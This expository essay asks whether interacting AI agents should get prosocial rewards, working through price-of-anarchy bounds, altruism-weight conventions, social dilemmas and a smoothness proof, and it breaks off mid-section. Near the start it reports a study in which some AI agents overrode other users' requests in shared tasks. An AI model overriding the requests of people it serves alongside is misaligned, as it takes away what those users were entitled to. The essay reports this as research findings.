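# Whether to Give Interacting AI Agents Prosocial Rewards: Price-of-Anarchy Results and the Evidence from Learning Agents

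## The design question and the notions it needs

A prosocial reward credits an AI agent for other agents' gains as well as its own. Designers have reason to consider one whenever several agents act in the same environment, because agents that each pursue their own gain often settle into behavior that leaves all of them worse off than necessary. Two research fields bear on whether such rewards help. In algorithmic game theory, which lies between economics and computer science, researchers prove bounds on how bad a system's stable outcomes can get. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they train several agents together by trial and error and record what the agents end up doing.

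People already give tasks to agents that interact with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users had to share something, such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some stalled as the team grew. Part of this may have had little to do with rewards, because blocking agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task did. Better communication doesn't remove every difficulty, though. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning each agent with its own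 user is not enough to prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge.

Suppose a developer sells purchasing agents to two firms. Every morning, each agent rents a day of processing time on one of two computing clusters, A or B, which do the job equally well. Cluster A costs $10 a day and cluster B costs $18, and firms that rent the same cluster on the same day split its price evenly. The developer chooses the reward each agent learns from, but not which cluster it rents. Should that reward count only the bill of the agent's own firm, or the other firm's bill too? The question gets harder if the firms buy from rival developers, each of whom controls only one of the two rewards.

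An agent's material payoff is what it gains or loses in the game, which here is its firm's bill. Its perceived payoff is what the developer built it to maximise, which is the material payoff plus any term that depends on what others get. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues make the same distinction in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), using terms from learning research. The environment supplies an "extrinsic" reward, and the agent learns from a "subjective" reward that also includes an intrinsic term.

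Agents act on their perceived payoffs, but we judge the outcome by their material payoffs. Bilò and Vinci (2024), in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, model behaviour with an altruistic cost and then score the outcome with the ordinary one. If the outcome were scored by perceived payoffs, a developer could improve the score by editing the reward while the agents went on renting the same clusters. The score also has to cover the whole system, as Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) stress in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, because one agent's higher reward may come at another's expense. Social welfare is therefore the sum of all agents' material payoffs, and social cost is the sum of their material costs.

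### Equilibrium and its price

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a cost or payoff for each combination of actions. The cluster case has two players with two actions each, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Agent 2 rents A | Agent 2 rents B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 rents A** | $5 and $5, total $10 | $10 and $18, total $28 |
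| **Agent 1 rents B** | $18 and $10, total $28 | $9 and $9, total $18 |

A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its cost by changing only its own action. In symbols, the combination s is an equilibrium if Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative action sᵢ′, where Cᵢ is player i's cost and s₋ᵢ is the other players' actions.

Suppose both agents are selfish. If both rent A, each firm pays $5, and an agent that switched to B alone would raise its firm's bill to $18. If both rent B, each firm pays $9, and an agent that switched to A alone would raise its firm's bill to $10. Neither agent has a reason to switch in either case, so both are equilibria, although sharing B costs the two firms $8 a day more in total. Renting different machines is not an equilibrium, because the agent on B can cut its firm's bill from $18 to $5 by switching to A.

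The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Here it is 18/10, or 1.8. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, which here is 10/10, or 1. (In games about payoffs the fraction flips, with the optimum on top, so that 1 still means perfect efficiency.)

Theorists usually state the price of anarchy for a whole class of games, where it means the largest ratio that any game in the class can produce. The cluster case is a fair cost-sharing game, in which each facility has a fixed price that its users split. Raising the price of B makes the bad equilibrium worse, but only up to $20. At that price each firm pays $10 on B, and an agent that left for A would pay the same. Above $20 it would leave. The ratio can therefore reach 2 in this two-player example. The cluster case adapts a two-facility example from *The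 Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), which gives the price of anarchy for this class as n when there are n selfish players.

The best equilibrium is not always optimal. In an affine congestion game, the cost of using a resource rises linearly with the number of users, as on a road that slows down with traffic. For selfish players in these games, Bilò and Vinci give a price of anarchy of 5/2 and a price of stability of about 1.577. Because the price of stability is above 1, some of these games have no optimal equilibrium.

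In a mixed equilibrium, each player draws its action independently from a fixed distribution, and no player can lower its expected cost by changing its own distribution. The cluster game has one in which each agent rents A with probability 1/14 and B otherwise. Either cluster then costs an agent about $9.64 on average, and the firms together pay about $19.29, more than in either "pure" equilibrium, where no agent randomises. Counting mixed equilibria raises this game's price of anarchy from 1.8 to about 1.93.

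Coarse correlated equilibria form an even larger set. In these, a shared random device picks an action for each player, and no player would do better on average by committing beforehand to a single fixed action. For example, suppose a coin sends both agents to A on heads and both to B on tails. Each firm then pays $7 on average. If its agent ignored the coin, it would pay an average of $7.50 by always renting A or $13.50 by always renting B. Widening the set of equilibria can raise the price of anarchy but never lower it, so two published figures are comparable only if they cover the same kind of equilibrium.

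### The altruistic reward

The standard way to build concern for others into a game takes a weighted average of an agent's own cost and the social cost. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, trace the idea to a 1997 suggestion by the economist John Ledyard and call the modified game the α-altruistic extension of the original. Player i's perceived cost becomes

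(1 − α) · Cᵢ + α · C,

where C is the social cost and α, the altruism weight, lies between 0 and 1. Players may have different weights; when all share one value, the game is uniformly altruistic. Since C contains Cᵢ, the own-cost parts recombine:

(1 − α) · Cᵢ + α · (Cᵢ + everyone else's costs) = Cᵢ + α · (everyone else's costs).

An altruistic agent thus counts its own cost in full and adds α times the cost of each other agent. With α = 1/2 and both agents on cluster A, the average gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5, and this shortcut gives 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. The shortcut requires C to be the sum of individual costs, so it fails for the social cost functions below that sum that Chen and colleagues also allow.

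At α = 0 the game is unchanged. At α = 1 every agent is impartial, since it minimises total cost and weighs a dollar on its own firm's bill the same as a dollar on the other's. Nothing in the model makes an agent put others ahead of itself. The added term counts only the others' material costs. If it counted their perceived costs, agent 1 would care about agent 2's care for agent 1, and so on. Negative values of α would describe spite, but several theorems about altruism do not carry over to them.

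The price of anarchy uses material costs, although agents act on perceived ones. When all n agents have the same α, this doesn't affect the ratio, because the perceived costs add up to (1 − α + αn) times the total material cost C for every combination of actions, and the factor cancels. At α = 1/2 and n = 2, for example, the factor is 1.5. Absolute totals do differ. In the cluster game, raising α from 0 to 1 doubles the perceived total for any given actions, while the material total stays the same. If agents have different weights, there is no common factor, and even the ratios can differ.

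Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of social cost in congestion games*, asks whether welfare at equilibrium must rise if users attach more weight to the social cost.

### One scale for the altruism weight

Anyone who compares answers to that question across papers runs into a nuisance, which is that authors measure altruism on different scales and often use the same letter for them. Hoefer and Skopalik's *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) weights social cost by β and own cost by 1 − β, so β is simply α. Caragiannis and co-authors, who studied altruism in congestion games in 2010, instead put a weight ξ on the costs of the *other* players only:

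(1 − ξ) · Cᵢ + ξ · (C − Cᵢ).

Dividing a perceived cost by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. Dividing this one by 1 − ξ gives the agent's own cost plus ξ/(1 − ξ) times everyone else's, so α = ξ/(1 − ξ) and ξ = α/(1 + α). A ξ of 1/3 corresponds to an α of 1/2, and a ξ of 1/2 to an α of 1, which is full impartiality. Larger values describe agents that care more about each other player than about themselves, which the α-altruistic extension rules out. Bilò and Vinci, who write θ for ξ, cite a favourable result that holds for θ below 0.7. That limit converts to an α of 7/3, at which an agent weighs each other player's costs more than twice as heavily as its own, so a reader who took 0.7 for an α would mistake it for moderate altruism.

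Learning researchers use their own conventions for weighting rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give an agent (1 − a) times its own reward plus a times its partner's, where a is the weight they call α. Their "fully prosocial" agent has a = 0.5, which is α = 1 on the common scale.

The conversion from a to α changes with more than two agents. In their five-player weak-link game, where the success of a joint project depends on the player who works least hard, they mixed in the average reward of the whole group rather than a partner's reward. If the mixing weight keeps its two-player form, each other agent gets a weight of a/5 and the agent itself gets 1 − a + a/5. At a = 0.5 these are 0.1 and 0.6, so α is only 1/6. Coordination stayed poor in that game even when all five agents were prosocial, but the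 low effective weight is a reason not to read much into that result.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) reverses the scale, with α = 1 for a completely selfish agent and α = 0 for a completely selfless one.

| Work | Perceived payoff | Value for a selfish agent | Value for equal weights | Altruism weight α |
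|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | (1 − α) own + α total | 0 | 1 | α |
| Hoefer and Skopalik | (1 − β) own + β total | 0 | 1 | β |
| Caragiannis and co-authors; Bilò and Vinci (θ for ξ) | (1 − ξ) own + ξ others' total | 0 | 1/2 | ξ/(1 − ξ) |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, two agents | (1 − a) own + a partner's | 0 | 1/2 | a/(1 − a) |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer, average of n agents | (1 − a) own + a group average | 0 | 1 | a/(n(1 − a) + a) |
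| Wei and colleagues, two agents, without the fairness term | a own + (1 − a) other's | 1 | 1/2 | (1 − a)/a |

The table leaves out inequity aversion because it penalises gaps between agents' earnings and puts no fixed weight on what others earn. Hughes and colleagues use α for the penalty on earning less than others, so their preferred value of 5 does not measure altruism as defined here.

### How independent learners respond to a reward

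An independent learner has a policy, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After the agent acts and receives a reward, the learning algorithm compares the reward with a predicted value and makes actions that beat the prediction more likely. The update treats the other agents as part of the environment. In the cluster case, a selfish agent whose counterpart is renting B pays $9 for B and $10 for A, so it gradually learns to choose B more often. If the counterpart were renting A, B would cost $18 and A would cost $5, and the agent would learn to choose A more often. The counterpart is learning too, so what the agent has learned may stop being correct, a difficulty that Maisonhaute and colleagues discuss as the moving target problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that if all the agents settle on fixed strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium.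 It is an equilibrium of the game with perceived payoffs, so a developer who adds an altruistic term may change which strategies the agents can settle on.

Selfish learners often converge to bad outcomes. The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a repeated game in which defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round, but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. Pairs of learners that each follow the gradient of their own payoff converge to mutual defection in this game, according to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026). Better algorithms don't fix this by themselves, because modern refinements still optimise each agent's own return, as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes.

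Adding other agents' rewards to an agent's own changes its objective, but also makes it harder for the agent to learn which of its actions raised the reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that share one reward. One walks away from a resource just as the other collects a different one, the reward goes up, and the first agent learns to walk away from resources. Peysakhovich and Lerer likewise warn that prosocial rewards can slow learning when an agent has little influence on what others earn.

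Results from the two fields appear to conflict on whether such rewards improve the outcome. Chen and colleagues proved that in fair cost-sharing games a uniform altruism weight of α raises the price of anarchy from n to n/(1 − α), so the guarantee gets worse as α increases. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that learners with much the same altruistic term reach the better outcome of a coordination game more often than selfish learners, and Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion helps groups of learners cooperate.

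## Conflicts of incentive and failures of coordination

Groups of agents end up with poor outcomes for two reasons, and a prosocial reward affects each differently. In an incentive conflict, the good outcome is not an equilibrium, because at least one agent would gain by leaving it. In a coordination failure, the good outcome is an equilibrium, but the agents are in a worse equilibrium that no agent would gain by leaving on its own. The two firms that share cluster B are in a coordination failure, since neither agent would leave cluster A if both were already there.

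The smallest games that show the difference have two players, who each cooperate or defect. Four letters stand for an agent's possible material payoffs.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Agent defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, call such a game a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must beat both mutual defection (R > P) and cooperating alone (R > S), and it must give the pair more in total than one agent exploiting the other (2R > T + S). Finally, an agent must have a reason to defect. This can be greed, because it gets more by exploiting a cooperating partner (T > R), fear that its partner might defect and leave it with the worst payoff (P > S), or both.

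The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, so each agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Chicken has greed without fear, and its pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one agent defects and the other cooperates. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) classifies these as a dominance game, an anti-coordination game and a coordination game, respectively. The first two involve a conflict of incentives, while a pair that defects in a Stag Hunt has failed to coordinate.

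For games with more than two players, Hughes and colleagues define greed and fear by how many of the other players cooperate. Greed is present if defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear is present if defecting gives a higher reward when few do.

People respond to both greed and fear. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, discusses a 2016 experiment in which Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini held T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1 and raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of one. Fear stayed at 1 while greed fell from 4 to 1, and the share of people who cooperated rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and then 60%. Raising R also makes cooperation more valuable to the pair, so greed may not account for the whole increase. Hashidate also cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Mengel in which fear helped to explain how often people cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's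 Dilemmas.

### Two thresholds for the altruism weight

Suppose both agents now have an altruism weight of α. An agent whose partner cooperates perceives R + αR if it cooperates too, and T + αS if it defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

(1 + α)R ≥ T + αS, or α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

An agent whose partner defects perceives S + αT if it cooperates, and P + αP if it defects as well. As long as T is above P, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium when

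S + αT > (1 + α)P, or α > (P − S)/(T − P).

We call these the greed threshold and the fear threshold. Each is an agent's gain from defecting divided by its partner's resulting loss. An agent that defects on a cooperator gains T − R while its partner loses R − S, so deterring it takes a weight of at least (T − R)/(R − S). An agent that cooperates with a defector loses P − S while its partner gains T − P.

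The greed threshold is a special case of a measure that works for any game. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, take an optimal outcome, look at each way a player could profit by deviating from it, and divide the player's gain by the resulting loss of social welfare. The largest such ratio is the weight on social welfare needed to stop every player from deviating. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the ratio is (T − R)/(2R − T − S). Apt and Schäfer add weighted social welfare to an agent's full payoff, so their figure equals the greed threshold only after conversion to the common scale.

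Both thresholds can be rewritten with the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, in the denominator:

greed threshold = (T − R) / [(R − P) + (P − S)]

fear threshold = (P − S) / [(R − P) + (T − R)]

It follows that the greed threshold is higher than the fear threshold exactly when greed is larger than fear. The thresholds coincide when greed and fear are equal, as in a game where each agent can pay 1 to give the other 3. Both thresholds are then 1/3, so agents give their money if their weight is above 1/3 and keep it if their weight is below. In most games greed and fear differ, so a range of weights lies between the thresholds.

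### Two Prisoner's Dilemmas that respond differently

The two games below are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so selfish agents defect in both. A weight of 1/2 changes each game differently.

| | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | T, R, P, S = 4, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Greed threshold | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear threshold | 1/4 | 1 |
| Perceived T, R, P, S at α = 1/2 | 5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 4, 4.5, 3, 2 |
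| The game has become | Chicken | a Stag Hunt |
| Pure equilibria, with total material payoff | one cooperates and one defects (5) | both cooperate (6); both defect (4) |

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, a weight of 1/2 is above the fear threshold but below the greed threshold. An agent facing a defector now prefers to cooperate, since it gives up 1 and its partner gains 4, but an agent facing a cooperator still prefers to defect. The pair settles into exploitation, with one agent cooperating and the other defecting, and the total rises from 2 to 5, out of a possible 6. The cooperating agent receives a material payoff of 0, less than the 1 it would have earned if both agents were selfish. A developer that supplies both agents may be content with the higher total, but the customer whose agent earns nothing probably won't be. Above 2/3, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

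In the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, the same weight is above the greed threshold and below the fear threshold. Mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one for every weight up to and including 1, where an agent facing a defector is indifferent. The altruistic term has turned an incentive conflict into a coordination problem. The agents can now sustain mutual cooperation if they reach it, but whether they reach it depends on what they expect of each other. At α = 1/2, an agent does better by cooperating only if it thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is more than 2/3.

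Hashidate shows that when agents do not know each other's weights, their expectations can determine whether they cooperate. His example is the 4, 3, 2, 0 game with 2 subtracted from every payoff, which does not change the thresholds. Each agent knows its own weight and that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1. If everyone expects defection, an agent needs a weight of 1 to cooperate, so practically nobody does. If everyone expects cooperation, a weight of 1/3 is enough, so everybody cooperates. Both expectations turn out to be correct, even though the payoffs and the distribution of weights are the same in each case.

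This happens because fear is larger than greed in that game, which makes cooperation a strategic complement, meaning that the more likely one agent is to cooperate, the more the other wants to. Where greed is larger, cooperation is a strategic substitute, since defecting is more tempting against a partner who is likely to cooperate. Hashidate's example with T, R, P, S = 10, 5, 1, 0 has a single symmetric equilibrium, in which about 57% of agents cooperate. Agents that keep adjusting to the previous round's cooperation rate can still fail to settle there, with the rate swinging between about 50% and 64%.

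Economists have known for some time that altruism can create coordination problems. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that altruistic preferences can produce coordination problems that selfish agents do not have. These problems can leave the group worse off than selfishness would. If S in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game is lowered to −3, so that an agent does very badly by cooperating alone, selfish agents still defect and earn 4 between them. At α = 1/2, altruism adds a mixed equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability 2/3. The agents then mismatch four times in nine, a mismatch yields a total of only 1, and the average total is about 3.6. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave such mixed equilibria out of their analysis because learning quickly pushes agents away from them, but a price of anarchy that covers mixed equilibria has to count this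 one.

### When a lone deviation hurts the others

The fear threshold exists only if the partner of a lone cooperator gains from its cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma or in Chicken this is always so, because T is above P. In a game of pure coordination, an agent that leaves the bad equilibrium alone may hurt its partner as well as itself. The perceived loss from leaving is then

(P − S) + α(P − T),

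and if P is above T this grows with α. A selfish agent stays at the bad equilibrium to avoid its own loss. An altruist has that reason too, and it also counts the harm that leaving would do to the other agent. In the cluster case, for example, an agent that leaves B by itself doubles the other firm's bill.

The philosopher Donald Regan gave a clear example of a coordination failure without a conflict of incentives. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), he imagined two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push. If both push, the world has a value of 10; if neither pushes, 6; and if only one pushes, 0. Both agents care only about the total value, so neither has a selfish motive. If neither is pushing, Whiff would reduce the total from 6 to 0 by pushing alone, so Whiff is right not to push, and so is Poof. If we split each total evenly between them, a lone push reduces each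 agent's share by 3. A selfish agent would count only its own loss of 3, while an impartial agent would count the total loss of 6.

Under act-utilitarianism, an act is right if no alternative open to the agent has better consequences. Regan concluded that everyone can satisfy this principle without producing the best possible outcome. The best outcome is always an equilibrium for impartial agents, because nobody can raise the total above its maximum. A worse outcome is also an equilibrium if no single agent can raise the total by acting differently.

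The same reasoning gives a quick test for two-by-two social dilemmas. At α = 1, mutual cooperation is always an equilibrium, because 2R > T + S is part of the definition. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium if 2P ≥ T + S, which means that one agent switching to cooperation would not raise the total payoff. This condition holds in the 4, 3, 2, 0 game, where both sides equal 4, but not in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where 2P is 2 and T + S is 5.

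J. L. Mackie, another philosopher, argued roughly that Whiff and Poof would both push, because two agents who know they are on the same side will choose the combination with the highest total. Regan agreed that they should push, but he pointed out that Mackie's argument doesn't use the act-utilitarian principle. Under that principle, Whiff shouldn't push if Poof for any reason doesn't. Something besides the agents' goals has to get them to the better equilibrium. Regan proposed a different way of deciding, in which each agent first finds out who else is willing to cooperate and then does its part in the best plan for that group. This leaves the agents' values unchanged. Regan's reply seems right to me as far as rewards go, since a reward term changes what an agent wants but doesn't directly affect what it expects others to do.

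Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* describes a less artificial case. A group of graduates all want to do as much good as they can. Political reform would do more good than donating to charity, but only if many of them work for it. Each graduate sees that few others are likely to, so each sensibly takes a well-paid job and donates. Their choices then make reform as unlikely as they had assumed.

The Stag Hunts that Peysakhovich and Lerer gave their learners are milder, because an agent that hunts alone harms only itself. In their basic version, a forager earns 1 whatever the other agent does, so T and P are equal. No altruism weight removes the foraging equilibrium in this version, but a larger weight doesn't strengthen that equilibrium either. A larger weight also makes hunting together look more valuable, which affects which equilibrium learners reach.

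Measures based only on the greed threshold capture none of this. Xu and colleagues derive a version of that threshold for rewards based on the logarithms of payoffs and assign the Stag Hunt an altruism level of 0, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium without any altruism. Apt and Schäfer likewise look for the smallest weight at which some equilibrium is optimal. Whiff and Poof would score 0 on either measure even if neither of them pushed.

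### Weights above 1

Raising the weight on others' payoffs above 1 to remove the remaining bad equilibria can leave every agent worse off. Suppose each of two agents can give the other a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 3 and raises the receiver's by 1. An agent that puts weight α on the other's payoff gives if α is more than 3. A selfish agent (α = 0) doesn't give, and neither does an impartial one (α = 1), because each gift lowers the total payoff by 2. A selfless agent, whose reward counts only the other's payoff, always gives. If both agents are selfless, each loses 3 and gains 1, so both are worse off by 2.

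Giving is the best action for a selfless agent whatever the other agent does, so mutual giving is the only equilibrium and better coordination would not help. Among selfish agents, the good outcome, in which nobody gives, was already stable, so the reward itself created the incentive conflict.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that nearly selfless agents may learn policies that are bad for themselves and inefficient for the group, so they used only selfish and impartial agents in their experiments. An agent that gives others' rewards a weight of at most 1 accepts a loss only if the others gain at least as much in total, which prevents wasteful sacrifices. If the weight is below 1, though, the agent may still take a small gain that causes someone else a larger loss.

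### A commons with more than one convention

Many real problems contain both kinds of failure. Hughes and colleagues trained agents to harvest apples that grow back more slowly, or not at all, when agents pick too many in one place. Incentives conflict because an agent that holds back gives up apples it could have had. The agents also have to coordinate their policies to avoid poor equilibria.

A small example lets us separate conflicts of incentive from failures of coordination. Two agents harvest from a north field and a south field. Each agent can rest the north field, rest the south field, or strip both. A field recovers only if both agents rest it, and the north field recovers better.

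| | Rest north | Rest south | Strip both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rest north** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Rest south** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Strip both** | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Selfish agents strip both fields and earn a total of 2. Once the weight α passes 1/4, stripping both fields is no longer an equilibrium, and resting the north field together is an equilibrium with a total of 8. Up to α = 2/3, there are also equilibria in which one agent rests the south field while the other strips everything, for a total of 5. Above 2/3 these disappear, but resting the south field together becomes an equilibrium, with a total of 6. An agent that leaves this equilibrium by switching to the north field alone cuts both payoffs from 3 to 1, and raising α further only increases the loss it perceives.

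Altruism thus solves the conflict over stripping but doesn't settle which field the agents choose. It even stabilizes the worse convention, which selfish agents would have abandoned to strip both fields. Some games have many such conventions, some better than others. In the Escalation game that Peysakhovich and Lerer used, two agents earn a point for every step they take together, and an agent loses more the later its partner breaks off. Stopping together after any given number of steps is an equilibrium, and the equilibria with more steps are better.

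So the distinction applies to particular outcomes and the ways of leaving them, and one game can contain both an incentive conflict and a coordination failure. The distinction is sharp for a given outcome, because either some agent gains by deviating alone or none does. How much altruism a conflict calls for, however, is a matter of degree. In *Dynamic utility*, Ito and Tanimoto (2020) divide greed and fear by R − P and plot games on a plane with the results as coordinates. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and games without a dilemma each occupy one quarter of the plane, and a game can lie very close to a border. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, raising T from 2.99 to 3.01 turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet an altruism weight of about 0.003 is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium again.

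Even a threshold can make a conflict look harder to resolve than it is. Apt and Schäfer give the tragedy of the commons an infinite selfishness level, which on the common scale means that only a weight of 1 makes the optimum an equilibrium. Near the optimum, a little overuse barely reduces the group's welfare and still benefits the user, so any weight below 1 leaves some incentive to overuse the resource. But the remaining loss can be tiny. Suppose two agents draw amounts x and y from a shared resource, and each unit drawn is worth 1 − x − y. In equilibrium, agents with weight α each draw 1/(3 + α). Selfish agents achieve 89% of the highest possible welfare, agents with a weight of 1/2 achieve 98%, and agents with a weight of 0.9 achieve 99.9%. By contrast, the agents that rest the south field earn 6 out of a possible 8 at a weight of 2/3 and still earn 6 at a weight of 1.

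## How uniform altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse

Altruistic agents can stay in a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would leave, because leaving would raise costs for the agents who remain. Suppose ten agents each need one of two equally good facilities. One facility costs 1 and the other costs 19, and the users of a facility split its cost evenly. An agent pays at most 1 at the cheap facility and at least 1.9 at the expensive one, so selfish agents all choose the cheap one and pay 0.1 each. The price of anarchy in this game is therefore 1 when agents are selfish.

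Now give all ten agents an altruism weight of 0.5 and start them on the expensive facility. Each agent can stay or leave.

| | Own cost | Total cost | Perceived cost at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay with the other nine** | 1.9 | 19 | 0.95 + 9.5 = 10.45 |
| **Leave alone** | 1 | 20 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 |

Every agent stays, and the group keeps paying 19 times as much as it needs to. An agent that left would save 0.9, but the other nine would have to split the 19 and would pay 1.9 more in total. At α = 0.5 the agent counts that harm as 0.95, slightly more than its own saving. The bad equilibrium exists whenever α is at least 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

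Each agent correctly calculates that leaving alone would raise the total cost from 19 to 20, because the group would then pay for both facilities. The total falls to 1 only when the last agent leaves, which no agent can bring about alone. Whiff and Poof had the same difficulty, but selfish agents in their place would have been stuck too, whereas in this game selfish agents leave the more expensive facility.

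Only the first departure from the expensive facility is hard to justify, because it makes the group pay for both facilities. A second departure keeps the total cost at 20. It would cut the departing agent's own cost from about 2.11 to 0.50 and raise the others' combined cost by the same amount, so that agent gains on balance at any α below 1. One stray agent could therefore lead the rest to leave the expensive facility, unless it went back first, which it would slightly prefer to do. The price of anarchy doesn't account for this or for how often learning agents reach the bad equilibrium.

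The same calculation works for any number of agents n and any price c of the expensive facility. An agent that leaves saves c/n and pays 1, and the others take over its c/n share. Its perceived gain is (1 − α)c/n − 1, so it stays as long as c is at most n/(1 − α). Ten selfish agents can get stuck on a facility that costs up to 10. With α = 0.5 the limit rises to 20, and with α = 0.9 it rises to 100. At α = 1 there is no limit, because one agent leaving by itself always adds 1 to the total cost. For the two purchasing agents, a weight of 1/2 raises the highest price at which both can get stuck on cluster B from $20 to $40.

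### The smoothness proof

These examples show that the price of anarchy for fair cost sharing is at least n/(1 − α). To show that no fair cost-sharing game does worse, Chen and colleagues adapted smoothness, a technique that the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden introduced for selfish players. It compares an equilibrium s with an optimal combination of actions s* by letting each agent in turn switch from its action in s to its action in s* while the others keep their actions in s. Because s is an equilibrium, no agent benefits from its own switch. If we can also bound the cost of these switches in terms of C(s) and C(s*), we get an upper limit on C(s).

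Write C₋ᵢ for the total cost of everyone except agent i. A game whose agents share the weight α is (λ, μ, α)-smooth if, for every two combinations of actions s and s*,

Σᵢ { Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) + α · [C₋ᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s)] } ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).

The expression in braces is agent i's own material cost after it switches, plus α times the change its switch causes in the others' material costs. At α = 0, the condition reduces to Roughgarden's.

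If a game is smooth with μ below 1, every equilibrium costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. The proof for a pure equilibrium s takes five steps.

1. No agent lowers its perceived cost by switching, so for every i, Cᵢ(s) + α · C₋ᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) + α · C₋ᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ).
2. Moving the others' costs to the right gives Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) + α · [C₋ᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s)].
3. Add these inequalities for all agents. The left side becomes C(s), and the right side becomes the left side of the smoothness condition.
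4. By smoothness, then, C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(s).
5. Subtracting μ · C(s) gives (1 − μ) · C(s) ≤ λ · C(s*), and dividing by 1 − μ, which is positive, gives C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

The proof uses only the fact that, in equilibrium, no agent would do better by switching to one particular fixed action. In a mixed or coarse correlated equilibrium this holds on average, so the same steps work with expected costs. They also work for no-regret learning, in which each agent's average cost is, in the long run, no higher than that of its best fixed action in hindsight. If the agents have no regret about their perceived costs, their average material cost in the long run is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Chen and colleagues use the term "robust price of anarchy" for the best bound that a proof of this kind can give.

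For fair cost sharing, λ = n and μ = α will do. To see why, rewrite the expression in braces as

(1 − α) · Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) + α · [C(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) − C(s)] + α · Cᵢ(s).

When agent i switches, the total cost rises by at most the price of any facilities that nobody was using before. Agent i pays for those facilities in full, so the increase is at most its new bill, Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ), and the first two terms together are also at most that bill. The new bill is at most n times what the agent pays in s*, because an agent always pays between 1/n of a facility's price and the full price. Each agent therefore contributes at most n · Cᵢ(s*) + α · Cᵢ(s), and adding these up gives n · C(s*) + α · C(s). With λ = n and μ = α, the bound λ/(1 − μ) is n/(1 − α).

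The altruism weight matters only through the last term, α · Cᵢ(s). When an agent leaves a facility that others still use, the remaining users have to cover its old share. An altruist therefore counts only a fraction 1 − α of what it saves by leaving, and will accept a bill 1/(1 − α) times as high as a selfish agent would before it leaves.

### Linear congestion games

In linear (or affine) congestion games, each extra user raises the others' costs instead of lowering them. Caragiannis and co-authors proved in 2010 that when all agents share the weight α, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is

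(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

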